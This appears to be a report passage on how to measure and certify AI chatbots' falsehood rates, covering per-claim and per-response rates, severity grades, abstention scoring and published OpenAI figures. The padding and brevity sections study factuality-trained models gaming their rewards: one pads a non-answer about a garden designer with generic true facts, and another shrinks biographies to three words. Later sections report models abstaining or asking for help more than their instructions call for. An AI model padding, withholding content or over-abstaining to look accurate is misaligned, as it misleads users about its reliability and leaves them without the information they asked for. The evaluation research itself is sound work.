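Forty-five percent of all answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Neither figure is a falsehood rate, because both include sourcing problems, and a true answer can be badly sourced. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 percent. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20 percent. Excluding the separate question about quotations, the journalists found significant inaccuracies in 464 answers (17 percent) and only minor ones in another 840 (31 percent). The share of inaccurate answers is therefore 17 percent if only significant errors count, and 48 percent if minor ones count too.

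Some of the errors clearly mattered, such as Perplexity's claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. How much others matter depends on the reader. ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", when the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered this a very relevant nuance, but another journalist might have called it minor.

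The project's organisers gave the journalists definitions and examples for each rating and concealed which assistant had written each answer. Staff at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence for every significant issue was clear and the classification correct. But the EBU and BBC don't report how often two journalists rating the same answer would have agreed. Their wording may also set a low threshold, because an error that "could" materially mislead is close to a fact that a shareholder "might" consider important, the test the Supreme Court rejected.

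### Errors in the key information

A long answer can get its most important fact wrong and still score well because so many of its other claims are true. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* measures the size of this effect using 6,733 questions from six datasets. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then made two altered copies of every answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. For example, one original answer identified Geronimo as a leader of the Apache, and the falsified copy made him a leader of the Sioux.

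The researchers scored all three versions with FActScore, which gives every claim equal weight. They also had GPT-4o label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the question, whether or not it was true. Their measures, called VITAL, use only the vital claims. The table gives the results for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact omitted | Key fact falsified |
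|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the key fact made the answer wrong but lowered the ordinary score by only 6 points, compared with 24 points for the score that counts only vital claims. The average answer contained about 22 claims, so one more false claim lowers the ordinary score by 4 or 5 points. Only about four of those claims were vital, so falsifying one lowers the vital score by about 25 points.

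Omitting the key fact barely changed either score. To detect omissions, the researchers listed in advance the facts each answer should include. When the model removed the key information, the share of vital facts present fell from 52 to 27 percent.

VITAL did less well on open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography. Falsifying the key fact lowered the share of supported claims by 7 points among vital claims and 5 points among all claims. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer vital, and it is hard to say whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

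The rule in the last row of the table, which counts any answer with an unsupported vital claim, caught nine in ten of the falsified answers but also 45 percent of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, but an assessor couldn't treat every flagged answer as wrong on the main point. The design also favours VITAL, because the same model chose which fact to falsify and later labelled the claims.

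Labels like these measure materiality but not severity. In an answer about who invented bleach, the advice to mix it with ammonia would probably count as "less important", even though the mixture gives off toxic gas. The researchers also leave open how much more a vital claim should weigh than the others. They tried ranking the claims and steadily reducing the weight down the list, but this assumes that each claim matters more than the next, which they say is usually untrue. They think the weights would need to reflect users' preferences and might vary with the subject.

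### One weighted score or a limit for each grade

For a general-purpose chatbot, an assessor could use severity to pick out the worst errors and materiality to sort the rest. A falsehood would be critical if it could seriously harm someone who relied on it. Any other falsehood would be major if it would change what a reasonable user believes or decides on the matter asked about, and minor if it would not. The ibuprofen answer contains eleven claims once statement 9 is split in two, and four of them are false. Statement 4 is critical, while statements 3 and 5 and the claim that Stewart Adams worked alone are minor.

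The assessor can then combine the grades into one weighted score or set a separate limit for each grade. Suppose that in every 10,000 claims, system A makes 100 minor errors, while system B makes 10 minor errors and 3 critical ones.

| Weight of a critical error | A's score | B's score | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13 | B |
| 25 | 100 | 85 | B |
| 50 | 100 | 160 | A |

The ranking of the two systems changes at a weight of 30. MQM's weight of 25 would put B ahead, and we can't determine from their answers whether 25 or 50 is right.

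The same thing happens with EBU and BBC's ratings of accuracy. Copilot and Gemini each had 675 answers. Copilot had 182 with minor inaccuracies and 124 with significant ones, while Gemini had 244 and 94. If the two grades count equally, Copilot is better, by 306 to 338. If a significant inaccuracy counts as five minor ones, Gemini is better, by 714 to 802. (These counts leave out the separate question about quotations, on which Gemini did worst, and come from 2025 versions of both systems.)

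A single score can rank any two systems and give developers a target, but it also lets them trade one kind of error for another. If one critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones, a new version with one more critical error and 25 fewer minor ones gets the same score as the old version, although it may be much more dangerous. The score is also hard to interpret because it isn't a proportion. The ibuprofen answer, for example, would have 28 points for 11 claims.

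With separate limits, a model can't make up for critical errors by making fewer minor ones. If a certificate allows 100 minor errors and one critical error per 10,000 claims, A passes and B fails. Readers can still calculate a weighted score from the published counts, but they can't recover the counts from the score, since a score of 85 could mean 10 minor errors and 3 critical ones, or 85 minor errors and no critical ones.

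To be 95 percent confident that a system makes fewer than one critical error in 10,000 claims, an assessor would need about 30,000 randomly chosen claims with no critical errors, even if errors don't cluster. Most claims couldn't do serious harm even if they were false, so the assessor can sort the claims by possible harm before checking them, much as VITAL labels claims for importance whether or not they are true. If 5 percent of the claims could be critical, the assessor has to check only 1,500 of the 30,000 for critical errors. This works only if the sorting misses very few dangerous claims, so the assessor should also check a sample of the claims that were set aside.

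Random samples will still miss dangerous errors that are rarer than this. Evans and colleagues propose deliberately searching for a system's worst falsehoods, which would usefully supplement random sampling. The results wouldn't belong in the falsehood rate, because the searchers choose questions likely to produce falsehoods.

Separate limits seem better for a certificate than a weighted score. The headline figure can remain the total falsehood rate, which counts every falsehood once, and the certificate can also set a much stricter limit on critical errors.

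### Objections to grading

The harm a falsehood does depends on who believes it. Statement 4 could injure someone on lisinopril but would rarely hurt a healthy twenty-year-old. Full Fact notes that outdated answers have real consequences when they affect people's rights or entitlements. An old benefit rate does a curious reader no harm but could keep someone who needs the money from applying.

Evans and colleagues reject a standard based on actual damage partly because it would be difficult and expensive to apply. Evaluators would have to trace events well beyond the conversation, and they could miss people who suffered only indirectly or never realised that a system had deceived them.

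An assessor can avoid most of these problems by grading foreseeable harm instead. The grader would read the conversation and ask what could happen to a reasonable person in the user's position who believed the claim. American courts similarly ask what a reasonable shareholder would think, not what the person suing thought. Statement 4 is critical because the user had mentioned lisinopril. It would be harder to grade if the user hadn't mentioned any medicine, since many people who ask about ibuprofen have high blood pressure and don't say so. A certificate could require graders to consider any group that makes up at least, say, 1 percent of likely users.

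Weights and limits are value judgements, on which an assessor has no special authority, but leaving out grades doesn't avoid the judgement. Counting every falsehood equally gives a wrong launch date the same weight as a dangerous medical claim. Separate limits at least make the choice easy to discuss. Patients' groups and developers can argue about whether one critical error in 10,000 claims is too many, whereas few people would have a view on whether a critical error should have a weight of 25 or 50.

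Developers may also contest the grades. If a system fails because of one critical error, its developer has an incentive to argue that the error was only major. Some companies already publish rates for serious errors alone, as OpenAI did with "major" errors for GPT-5 and Pieces Technologies did with "severe" hallucinations in clinical software. Such a rate depends on the graders' threshold for a serious error, and a company that grades its own errors can change that threshold.

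The assessor can reduce disputes by publishing the definitions and worked examples before the test, and by having at least two people grade each falsehood without knowing which system produced it. A rule for doubtful cases also helps, such as Abridge's rule that an inaccurate claim is graded at least moderate if it could plausibly affect a patient's care. Publishing the total falsehood rate limits what a developer can gain from an appeal, because a falsehood regraded from critical to minor still counts in the total. The assessor should also recheck a random sample of the low grades, as with appeals against verdicts.

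These grades and limits only help if graders can apply the definitions consistently, so the assessor should run a trial on falsehoods from other systems and publish how often the graders agreed. If they often disagree about whether an error is major or minor, it would be better to merge those two grades before the test and keep only the limits on critical errors and on the total.

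## Choosing between a rate per claim and a rate per response

A limit on falsehoods needs a denominator, whatever grades the assessor uses. In a limit of one critical error in 10,000 claims, the denominator is the number of claims. But people read whole answers, so a buyer may care more about the share of answers that contain a falsehood than about the share of claims that are false.

The rate per claim is the number of false claims divided by the number of claims. The rate per response is the number of responses with at least one false claim divided by the number of responses. In the ibuprofen answer, with statement 9 split in two, 4 of 11 claims (36.4 percent) are false. If the developer corrected three of the four errors, the rate per claim would fall to 9.1 percent, but the answer would still count as a response with a false claim.

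### Pooled and averaged rates

An assessor can calculate the rate per claim for a set of responses in two ways. Suppose a system gives a short answer with two claims, one of them false, and a long answer with 18 claims, all true.

| | Claims | False claims | Rate per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Long answer | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Both, pooled | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Both, averaged | | | 25% |

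The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the system wrote is false. The averaged rate is the mean of the two answers' rates, so the short answer counts as much as the long one. The rate per response is 50 percent.

Published figures use both rates. FActScore averages the rates of individual responses, whereas OpenAI reports a percentage of claims across responses, which seems to mean that it pools them. The difference can be large. In a test by Amatya and colleagues, a small Llama model wrote biographies with an average of 27.6 claims, of which the checker found support for 12.0. The pooled share of supported claims was 43 percent, but the averaged share was 35 percent. The average was lower partly because the researchers scored responses without any claims as zero, and perhaps also because shorter biographies were less accurate.

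The pooled rate seems better for a certificate, because it describes the claims that reach users and one very short answer can't move it much. But long answers dominate it. A research report with 500 claims counts as much as 100 answers with five claims each, so an assessor who tests a system on both should publish a separate pooled rate for each kind of task.

### From claims to responses

Suppose every claim has the same chance p of being false, and an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. A response with n claims is then free of falsehoods with probability (1 − p)^n, so

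share of responses with a falsehood = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of claims are false, the formula gives these rates:

| Claims in each response | Responses with a falsehood |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% |

Real errors often cluster, as when a model describes the wrong person, and the formula then overstates the share of responses affected. With 100 responses of 20 claims each, a 1 percent rate means 20 false claims. They could all be in one response or in 20 different ones, so the rate per response could be anything from 1 to 20 percent. The assessor has to count the affected responses because the rate per claim isn't enough to calculate the number.

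On the same day, OpenAI published two documents with very different error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the model a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five areas, including law and tax, when it could browse the web. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9 percent of its ChatGPT answers with search were free of errors, so 6.1 percent contained at least one. The prompts differed, but OpenAI notes that error rates per claim are far lower than rates per response because most responses contain many claims.

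A checker's mistakes also add up over a response. If the checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims, a system that makes only true claims will appear to state a falsehood in 18.2 percent of its 20-claim responses. The assessor should therefore recheck a rejected claim especially carefully when it is the only rejected claim in its response.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI published both kinds of rate when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for errors in the answers. The table gives the values from OpenAI's chart. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that every claim was either correct or incorrect.

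| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The falsehood rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65 percent lower per claim than that of its predecessor, o3, and 78 percent lower per response. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26 percent per claim and 44 percent per response. Both reductions are larger per response, so a marketing department would presumably prefer those figures.

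The two columns of percentages don't count the same errors, however. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the rate per claim includes minor and major errors, but the rate per response includes only responses with at least one major error. A response with only minor errors is therefore counted as having none. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't define the difference between minor and major errors.

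The reported rate of 4.8 percent of responses doesn't fully show how often gpt-5-thinking said something false. The model's responses contained about 7.5 claims each, and if errors were independent, about 29 percent of responses would have contained at least one error. The reported rate is lower partly because it leaves out minor errors and probably also because errors cluster, but the published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

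Making fewer claims may also have helped. By the same calculation, gpt-5-thinking made about 15 percent fewer claims per response than o3, so each response had fewer chances to contain an error. The grader also adds uncertainty. People who independently judged claims it had extracted agreed with it 75 percent of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

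In later releases, the rate per claim improved more than the rate per response. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found GPT-5.4's claims 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses only 18 percent less likely to contain any error. Either longer answers or a high error rate could cause such a gap. If the share of false claims in 20-claim answers falls from 9 to 6 percent, the formula gives a fall from 85 to 71 percent in the share of answers with an error. This is a relative drop of only 16 percent, because many answers that had several errors still have one.

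The newsletter karozieminski reports from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct about 23 percent more often than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3 percent less likely to contain an error. The newsletter attributes this gap to longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the rate per claim. It measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error that a user had flagged.

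Even figures with the same label may not be comparable between documents. According to the news site Aigazine, the December 2025 card reports that 1.1 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false and 7.3 percent of its responses had a major error. If those values are right, its rate per claim had fallen by three-quarters since August, while its rate per response had risen by half. The prompts or the grader may have changed. The model may have changed too, since OpenAI warns that it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones.

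### Padding and brevity

A developer can lower the rate per claim by adding easy true claims. If 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, its rate is 20 percent. Adding 30 true claims, such as "Ibuprofen comes in tablets" and "Tablets are a common form of medicine", brings it to 2 of 40, or 5 percent. The user still reads both falsehoods, along with 30 useless claims. Padding doesn't lower the rate per response, since the answer still contains a falsehood.

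The rate per response instead rewards making fewer claims. If 1 percent of a system's claims are false, cutting its answers from 20 claims to 5 reduces the rate per response from 18.2 to 4.9 percent under the formula, although no claim has become more reliable. A developer could lower the rate further by cutting the riskiest claims first, but those may be the ones the user most needs.

Amatya and colleagues found both habits when they examined five methods that train models to be more factual but reward different things. Their October 2026 work was the first independent reproduction of all five.

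| Method | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| FLAME | A larger share of supported claims in answers to factual questions |
| FactAlign | A score that combines the share of supported claims with their number |
| KnowRL | A correct short answer most, then declining to answer, then a wrong answer |
| FactGRPO | Mainly the share of supported claims, calculated so that longer answers score slightly higher |
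| FAITH | A correct short answer, with account taken of what the model seems to know |

The researchers first tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setting, but did not fully succeed for any method. FLAME improved factual accuracy, for example, but the claim that it did so without reducing helpfulness did not hold. FactAlign's published model beat the model it started from, while a retrained version got worse. The researchers trained FactGRPO for only about a tenth of its original steps, so its small gains are weak evidence about the full method.

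They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the results on biographies, general factual instructions and two sets of short questions. No method substantially improved on the untrained model. The next table shows the average share of supported claims in the two long-answer tests, before and after a language model removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biographies: supported | After relevance filter | General instructions: supported | After relevance filter |
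|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH had the highest share of supported claims on biographies because it made hardly any claims. Its training examples were short answers to quiz-like questions, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. It made only 0.2 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 15.6 for the untrained model, so a rate per response would have made it look very successful. It scored low on general instructions because answers with no claims counted as zero. KnowRL's reward was also built for short questions, but its answers to longer prompts grew longer and less accurate.

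FactGRPO's reward increases when a model adds irrelevant true claims. Its main part is S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number with support. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding 30 irrelevant supported claims raises the score to 38/41, or 0.93. In an example from Amatya and colleagues, a model asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This response scored 0.93 for factuality. The reward also has a relevance part, but it adds at most 0.1.

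For the five models that answered at length, including the untrained one, removing irrelevant claims lowered the supported share by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. FactGRPO fell from first to a tie for fourth on general instructions. These drops are upper bounds because the filter removed too many claims. Where two human annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, the filter was correct for 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed.

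The untrained model also padded its answers, and on biographies it lost more from the filter than any trained model did. The experiment therefore shows that padding raises the reward, but not that this short training run taught the model to pad more. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a small model, and longer training could increase the padding or produce real gains. They also found little difference between training on the model's current answers and training on a fixed set collected beforehand.

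### Measures that resist padding or brevity

Researchers have several remedies, and three versions of one hypothetical answer are enough to compare them. The original makes 10 relevant claims, 2 of them false. The padded version adds 30 irrelevant true claims. The short version keeps only 2 of the original's true claims.

| Measure | Original | Padded | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per claim | 20% | 5% | 0% |
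| Contains a falsehood? | Yes | Yes | No |
| F1@10 (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Rate per relevant claim | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Falsehoods per question | 2 | 2 | 0 |

F1@K combines accuracy with the amount of correct information. If S of an answer's T claims have support, and a good answer should contain K supported claims, then

P = S / T,

R = min(1, S / K),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with a score of zero if S is zero. P is the share of claims that have support, and R is how far the answer gets toward K supported claims. The short answer has a perfect P but an R of only 0.2, so it scores badly. Once an answer reaches K, more supported claims can't raise R, but they still raise P, which is why the padded answer scores best. F1@K discourages brevity but not padding.

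The choice of K also affects the result. Amatya and colleagues set K at 20 for biographies, the median number of claims in an earlier set of model answers. In an earlier scoring, the same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared when K rose from 20 to 23. An assessor should therefore choose K for each question before the test, without using the tested systems' answers.

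Majithia and colleagues do this by setting K to the number of facts in each question's reference answer. They count a claim as supported only if the reference answer backs it, so padding and useful extra facts should both lower the score. They also report how many more claims each system made than the reference answer contained. Without example answers in the prompt, the 11 models they tested averaged between 5.4 and 16.6 extra claims. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the most extra claims and the highest F1@K, at 0.87. An average of 0.87 requires at least 77 percent of its claims to have counted as supported. That seems high for such long answers, and the small Llama model that judged them may have accepted too many claims.

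F1@K isn't a falsehood rate. A score of 0.8 could mean that 80 percent of the claims have support and the answer contains 80 percent of K, the desired number of supported claims, or that a third of the claims lack support but the answer still contains at least K supported ones.

A relevance filter that works well removes the benefit of padding. For checking GPT-5 on public factuality tests, OpenAI instructs the grader to list only relevant claims, but counts a claim as relevant if its subject is related to any subject in the prompt. General facts about garden designers would probably pass. A stricter filter would remove them, but like SAFE's relevance step, it could also remove falsehoods before anyone checks them. It seems safer to keep every claim in the main count and publish the rate for relevant claims beside it.

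Another remedy adjusts the score for length. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, grades each answer against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' questions, the deduction is 1.47 points per 500 extra characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Terra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.7 to 55.6 before the adjustment, and the two tied at 57.0 after it.

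Adjusting a score to favor short answers makes sense for a test that rewards length. A rate per response already rewards brevity, and a bonus for short answers would make that worse. The adjusted rate would also no longer be a share of anything a user could count. The assessor can allow for length more simply by reporting the rate per response separately for answers with, say, up to 5 claims, 6 to 20 claims and more than 20.

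The number of falsehoods per question, one of the four measures that Evans and colleagues suggested, is easier to interpret. Padding an answer with true claims doesn't change it, and neither does splitting true claims more finely. Unlike the rate per response, it also distinguishes an answer with ten falsehoods from an answer with one. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made about 70 percent fewer incorrect claims per response than o3 (0.34 compared with 1.12). But an answer with almost no claims still gets an excellent score.

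### Guarantees for whole responses

Some researchers have built systems that keep the rate per response below a chosen limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this by deleting doubtful claims before the user sees them. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit on future errors from a sample of past cases.

The method first splits an answer into claims and gives each a confidence score, for instance from how often the claim recurs in repeated answers. Annotators then check the claims in a sample of answers. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest cut-off that would delete every false claim. They then choose a cut-off high enough for the required share of answers. With 99 answers and a target of 90 percent, they take the 90th lowest cut-off. The system then deletes every claim that scores below it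 from future answers.

If future questions resemble those in the sample, at least 90 percent of the filtered answers will, on average, contain no falsehood by the annotators' standard. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, because poor scores raise the cut-off and lead to more deletions. In tests with biographies, short factual questions and mathematics, Mohri and Hashimoto achieved guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text.

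An almost empty answer can satisfy the guarantee too. The filter might reduce the ibuprofen answer to statements 1 and 10, that ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug and that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor. Both are true, but the user still doesn't know whether it is safe to take the two drugs together. Stricter limits make this more likely. With 99 sample answers and a limit of 1 percent, the cut-off has to be high enough for every answer in the sample. If the model confidently repeats a popular misconception in just one of them, the filter may have to delete nearly everything the model writes.

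The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a system could meet a 90 percent target by succeeding on 95 percent of answers about common subjects and only 60 percent about rare ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address this by making the guarantee depend on the kind of question. They also train better confidence scores and weaken the guarantee on hard questions where a stricter one would delete too much of the answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, deal with chains of reasoning, where deleting one step can leave the next without support. Their method keeps a step only together with the steps it depends on.

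These methods could help a developer meet a certificate's limit. The assessor should still test the filtered answers independently, because the guarantee depends on which sample questions the developer chose. The assessor should also report how many correct claims the filter deletes.

### Setting both limits

A certificate can use the same sample to set one limit on the pooled rate per claim and another on the share of responses with any falsehood. Padding responses lowers only the rate per claim, while shortening them indiscriminately lowers mainly the rate per response. The certificate should also report the average number of claims per response, so that readers can see whether an improvement came with a change in length.

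The limits per claim and per response shouldn't be the same number. If each response contains 20 claims and errors are independent, a limit of 1 percent of responses allows only about one false claim in 2,000. An assessor might instead allow falsehoods in 1 percent of claims and 10 percent of responses, and state both units wherever the figures appear. The count per response should include responses with only minor errors, which OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 left out. The assessor should also report major and critical errors separately.

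A system that gives only its two safest claims could still meet both limits. To prevent this, the assessor can list the necessary facts for each test question in advance, as VITAL does, and require the system to supply a minimum share of them. For the ibuprofen question, the list would include the interaction with lisinopril. Preparing such lists takes work, but a few hundred questions may be enough to show whether a system achieves its low falsehood rate by leaving out what users asked for.

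## Counting refusals and empty answers

A system that replies "I don't know" to every question never says anything false. If an assessor asks it 1,000 questions, the share of responses containing a falsehood is 0 of 1,000, which passes any limit. The share of claims that are false is 0 of 0, which is undefined. "I don't know" shouldn't count as a true claim, or the system would get a perfect rate per claim as well. A buyer couldn't tell from either figure that the system is useless.

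Ordinary systems decline some questions and answer others, so their falsehood rates depend on what the assessor does with the declined ones.

### Three rates for short questions

The choice is easiest to see in tests of short factual questions with one right answer each. Suppose a model answers C questions correctly and W wrongly, and abstains on A.

| Rate | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
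| Errors per question | W / (C + W + A) | The chance that a question gets a wrong answer |
| Errors per attempt | W / (C + W) | The chance that an answer is wrong, if the model gives one |
| Errors per miss | W / (W + A) | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one |

In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of this kind. The last three rows below follow from the first three.

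| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Errors per question | 26% | 75% |
| Errors per attempt | 54% | 76% |
| Errors per miss | 33% | 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini had the lower error rate on all three measures, by margins that varied a lot. Its errors per question were about a third of o4-mini's, while its errors per attempt were more than two-thirds of o4-mini's. A reader who saw only its 26 percent error rate per question might not realise that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

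The three rates can also move in different directions when a system changes. The next table starts with an invented system that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10.

| Change to the system | Errors per question | Errors per attempt | Errors per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11.1% | 50% |
| It declines 5 questions it used to get wrong | 5% | 5.9% | 25% |
| It declines 40 questions it used to get right | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
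| It learns the answers to 9 questions it used to decline | 10% | 10.1% | 90.9% |

Errors per miss improve when the system withholds 40 right answers and get much worse when it learns nine new answers. Errors per attempt move in the right direction in both cases, but a developer can still lower them by having the system answer only the easiest questions. When Amatya and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the FLAME method, its errors per attempt on SimpleQA fell from 82 to 78.5 percent, but the share of questions it answered correctly also fell, from 3.4 to 3.2 percent. The model declined 85 percent of the questions instead of 81 percent.

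### A "hallucination rate" of 73 percent

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes errors per miss under the name "hallucination rate". Partly right answers count as misses but not as errors. The company's original test, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

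On the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of the questions correctly, a record at the time, and had a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent. That rate covers only the 32.8 percent of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 24 percent of all the questions. Someone who saw only the hallucination rate might think that the model was usually wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, was less accurate, at 65.4 percent, but had a lower hallucination rate, at 63.6 percent.

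Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The two models had the same net score because the newer one gained about as many wrong answers as right ones. Anthropic, which develops both models, reports a similar pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1. It abstains less often than Mythos 5, gets more questions right and more wrong, and has a slightly lower net score.

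On the current version, Claude Fable 5.1 still has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Some figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

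Claude Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions in every 100 right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while someone who can't would probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but isn't among the top three for net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

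Errors per miss measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, which is useful to a developer. But a certificate shouldn't present them as a falsehood rate, because users can't know which of their questions the model will miss.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers have had little reason to teach models to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason models still make things up. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about three right by luck and state about 997 falsehoods, but it will score higher on accuracy than a model that admits ignorance. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI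 examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues showed how judging models by accuracy discourages developers from reducing errors. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent of questions, but it cut right answers from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the one that abstains, even though it makes about a third as many errors.

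Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering pays only if this is more than the 0 points for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

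p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0.

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 version misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A model that is 60 percent sure of the date the US approved lisinopril should give the date at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.75.

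On SimpleQA, deducting more than about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a deduction of 1 point, they score −4 and −51 per 100 questions, respectively, while a model that never answered would score 0. This comparison is a little unfair because the prompts didn't mention a penalty. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and abstain otherwise. When instructed to always give its best guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

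### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The remedy assumes that models can adjust to the stated rule, and so far they do so badly. In Kalai and colleagues' own test, all four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough, and all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Abstaining whenever two answers disagreed improved every model's score at every penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that average scores fell below zero as the penalty grew, and that telling models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer did not help.

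Models can also ask for help more often than their instructions call for. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models were told to answer four-option questions, or to ask for help if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o asked for help on 47 percent of questions when the threshold was 10 percent, although a random guess would have been right 25 percent of the time.

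Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether the threshold itself affects how often models abstain. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models. With the rule stated at a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher threshold should not lower it. The models seem to have responded to the suggestion that they could abstain, and hardly at all to the threshold. Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may do better.

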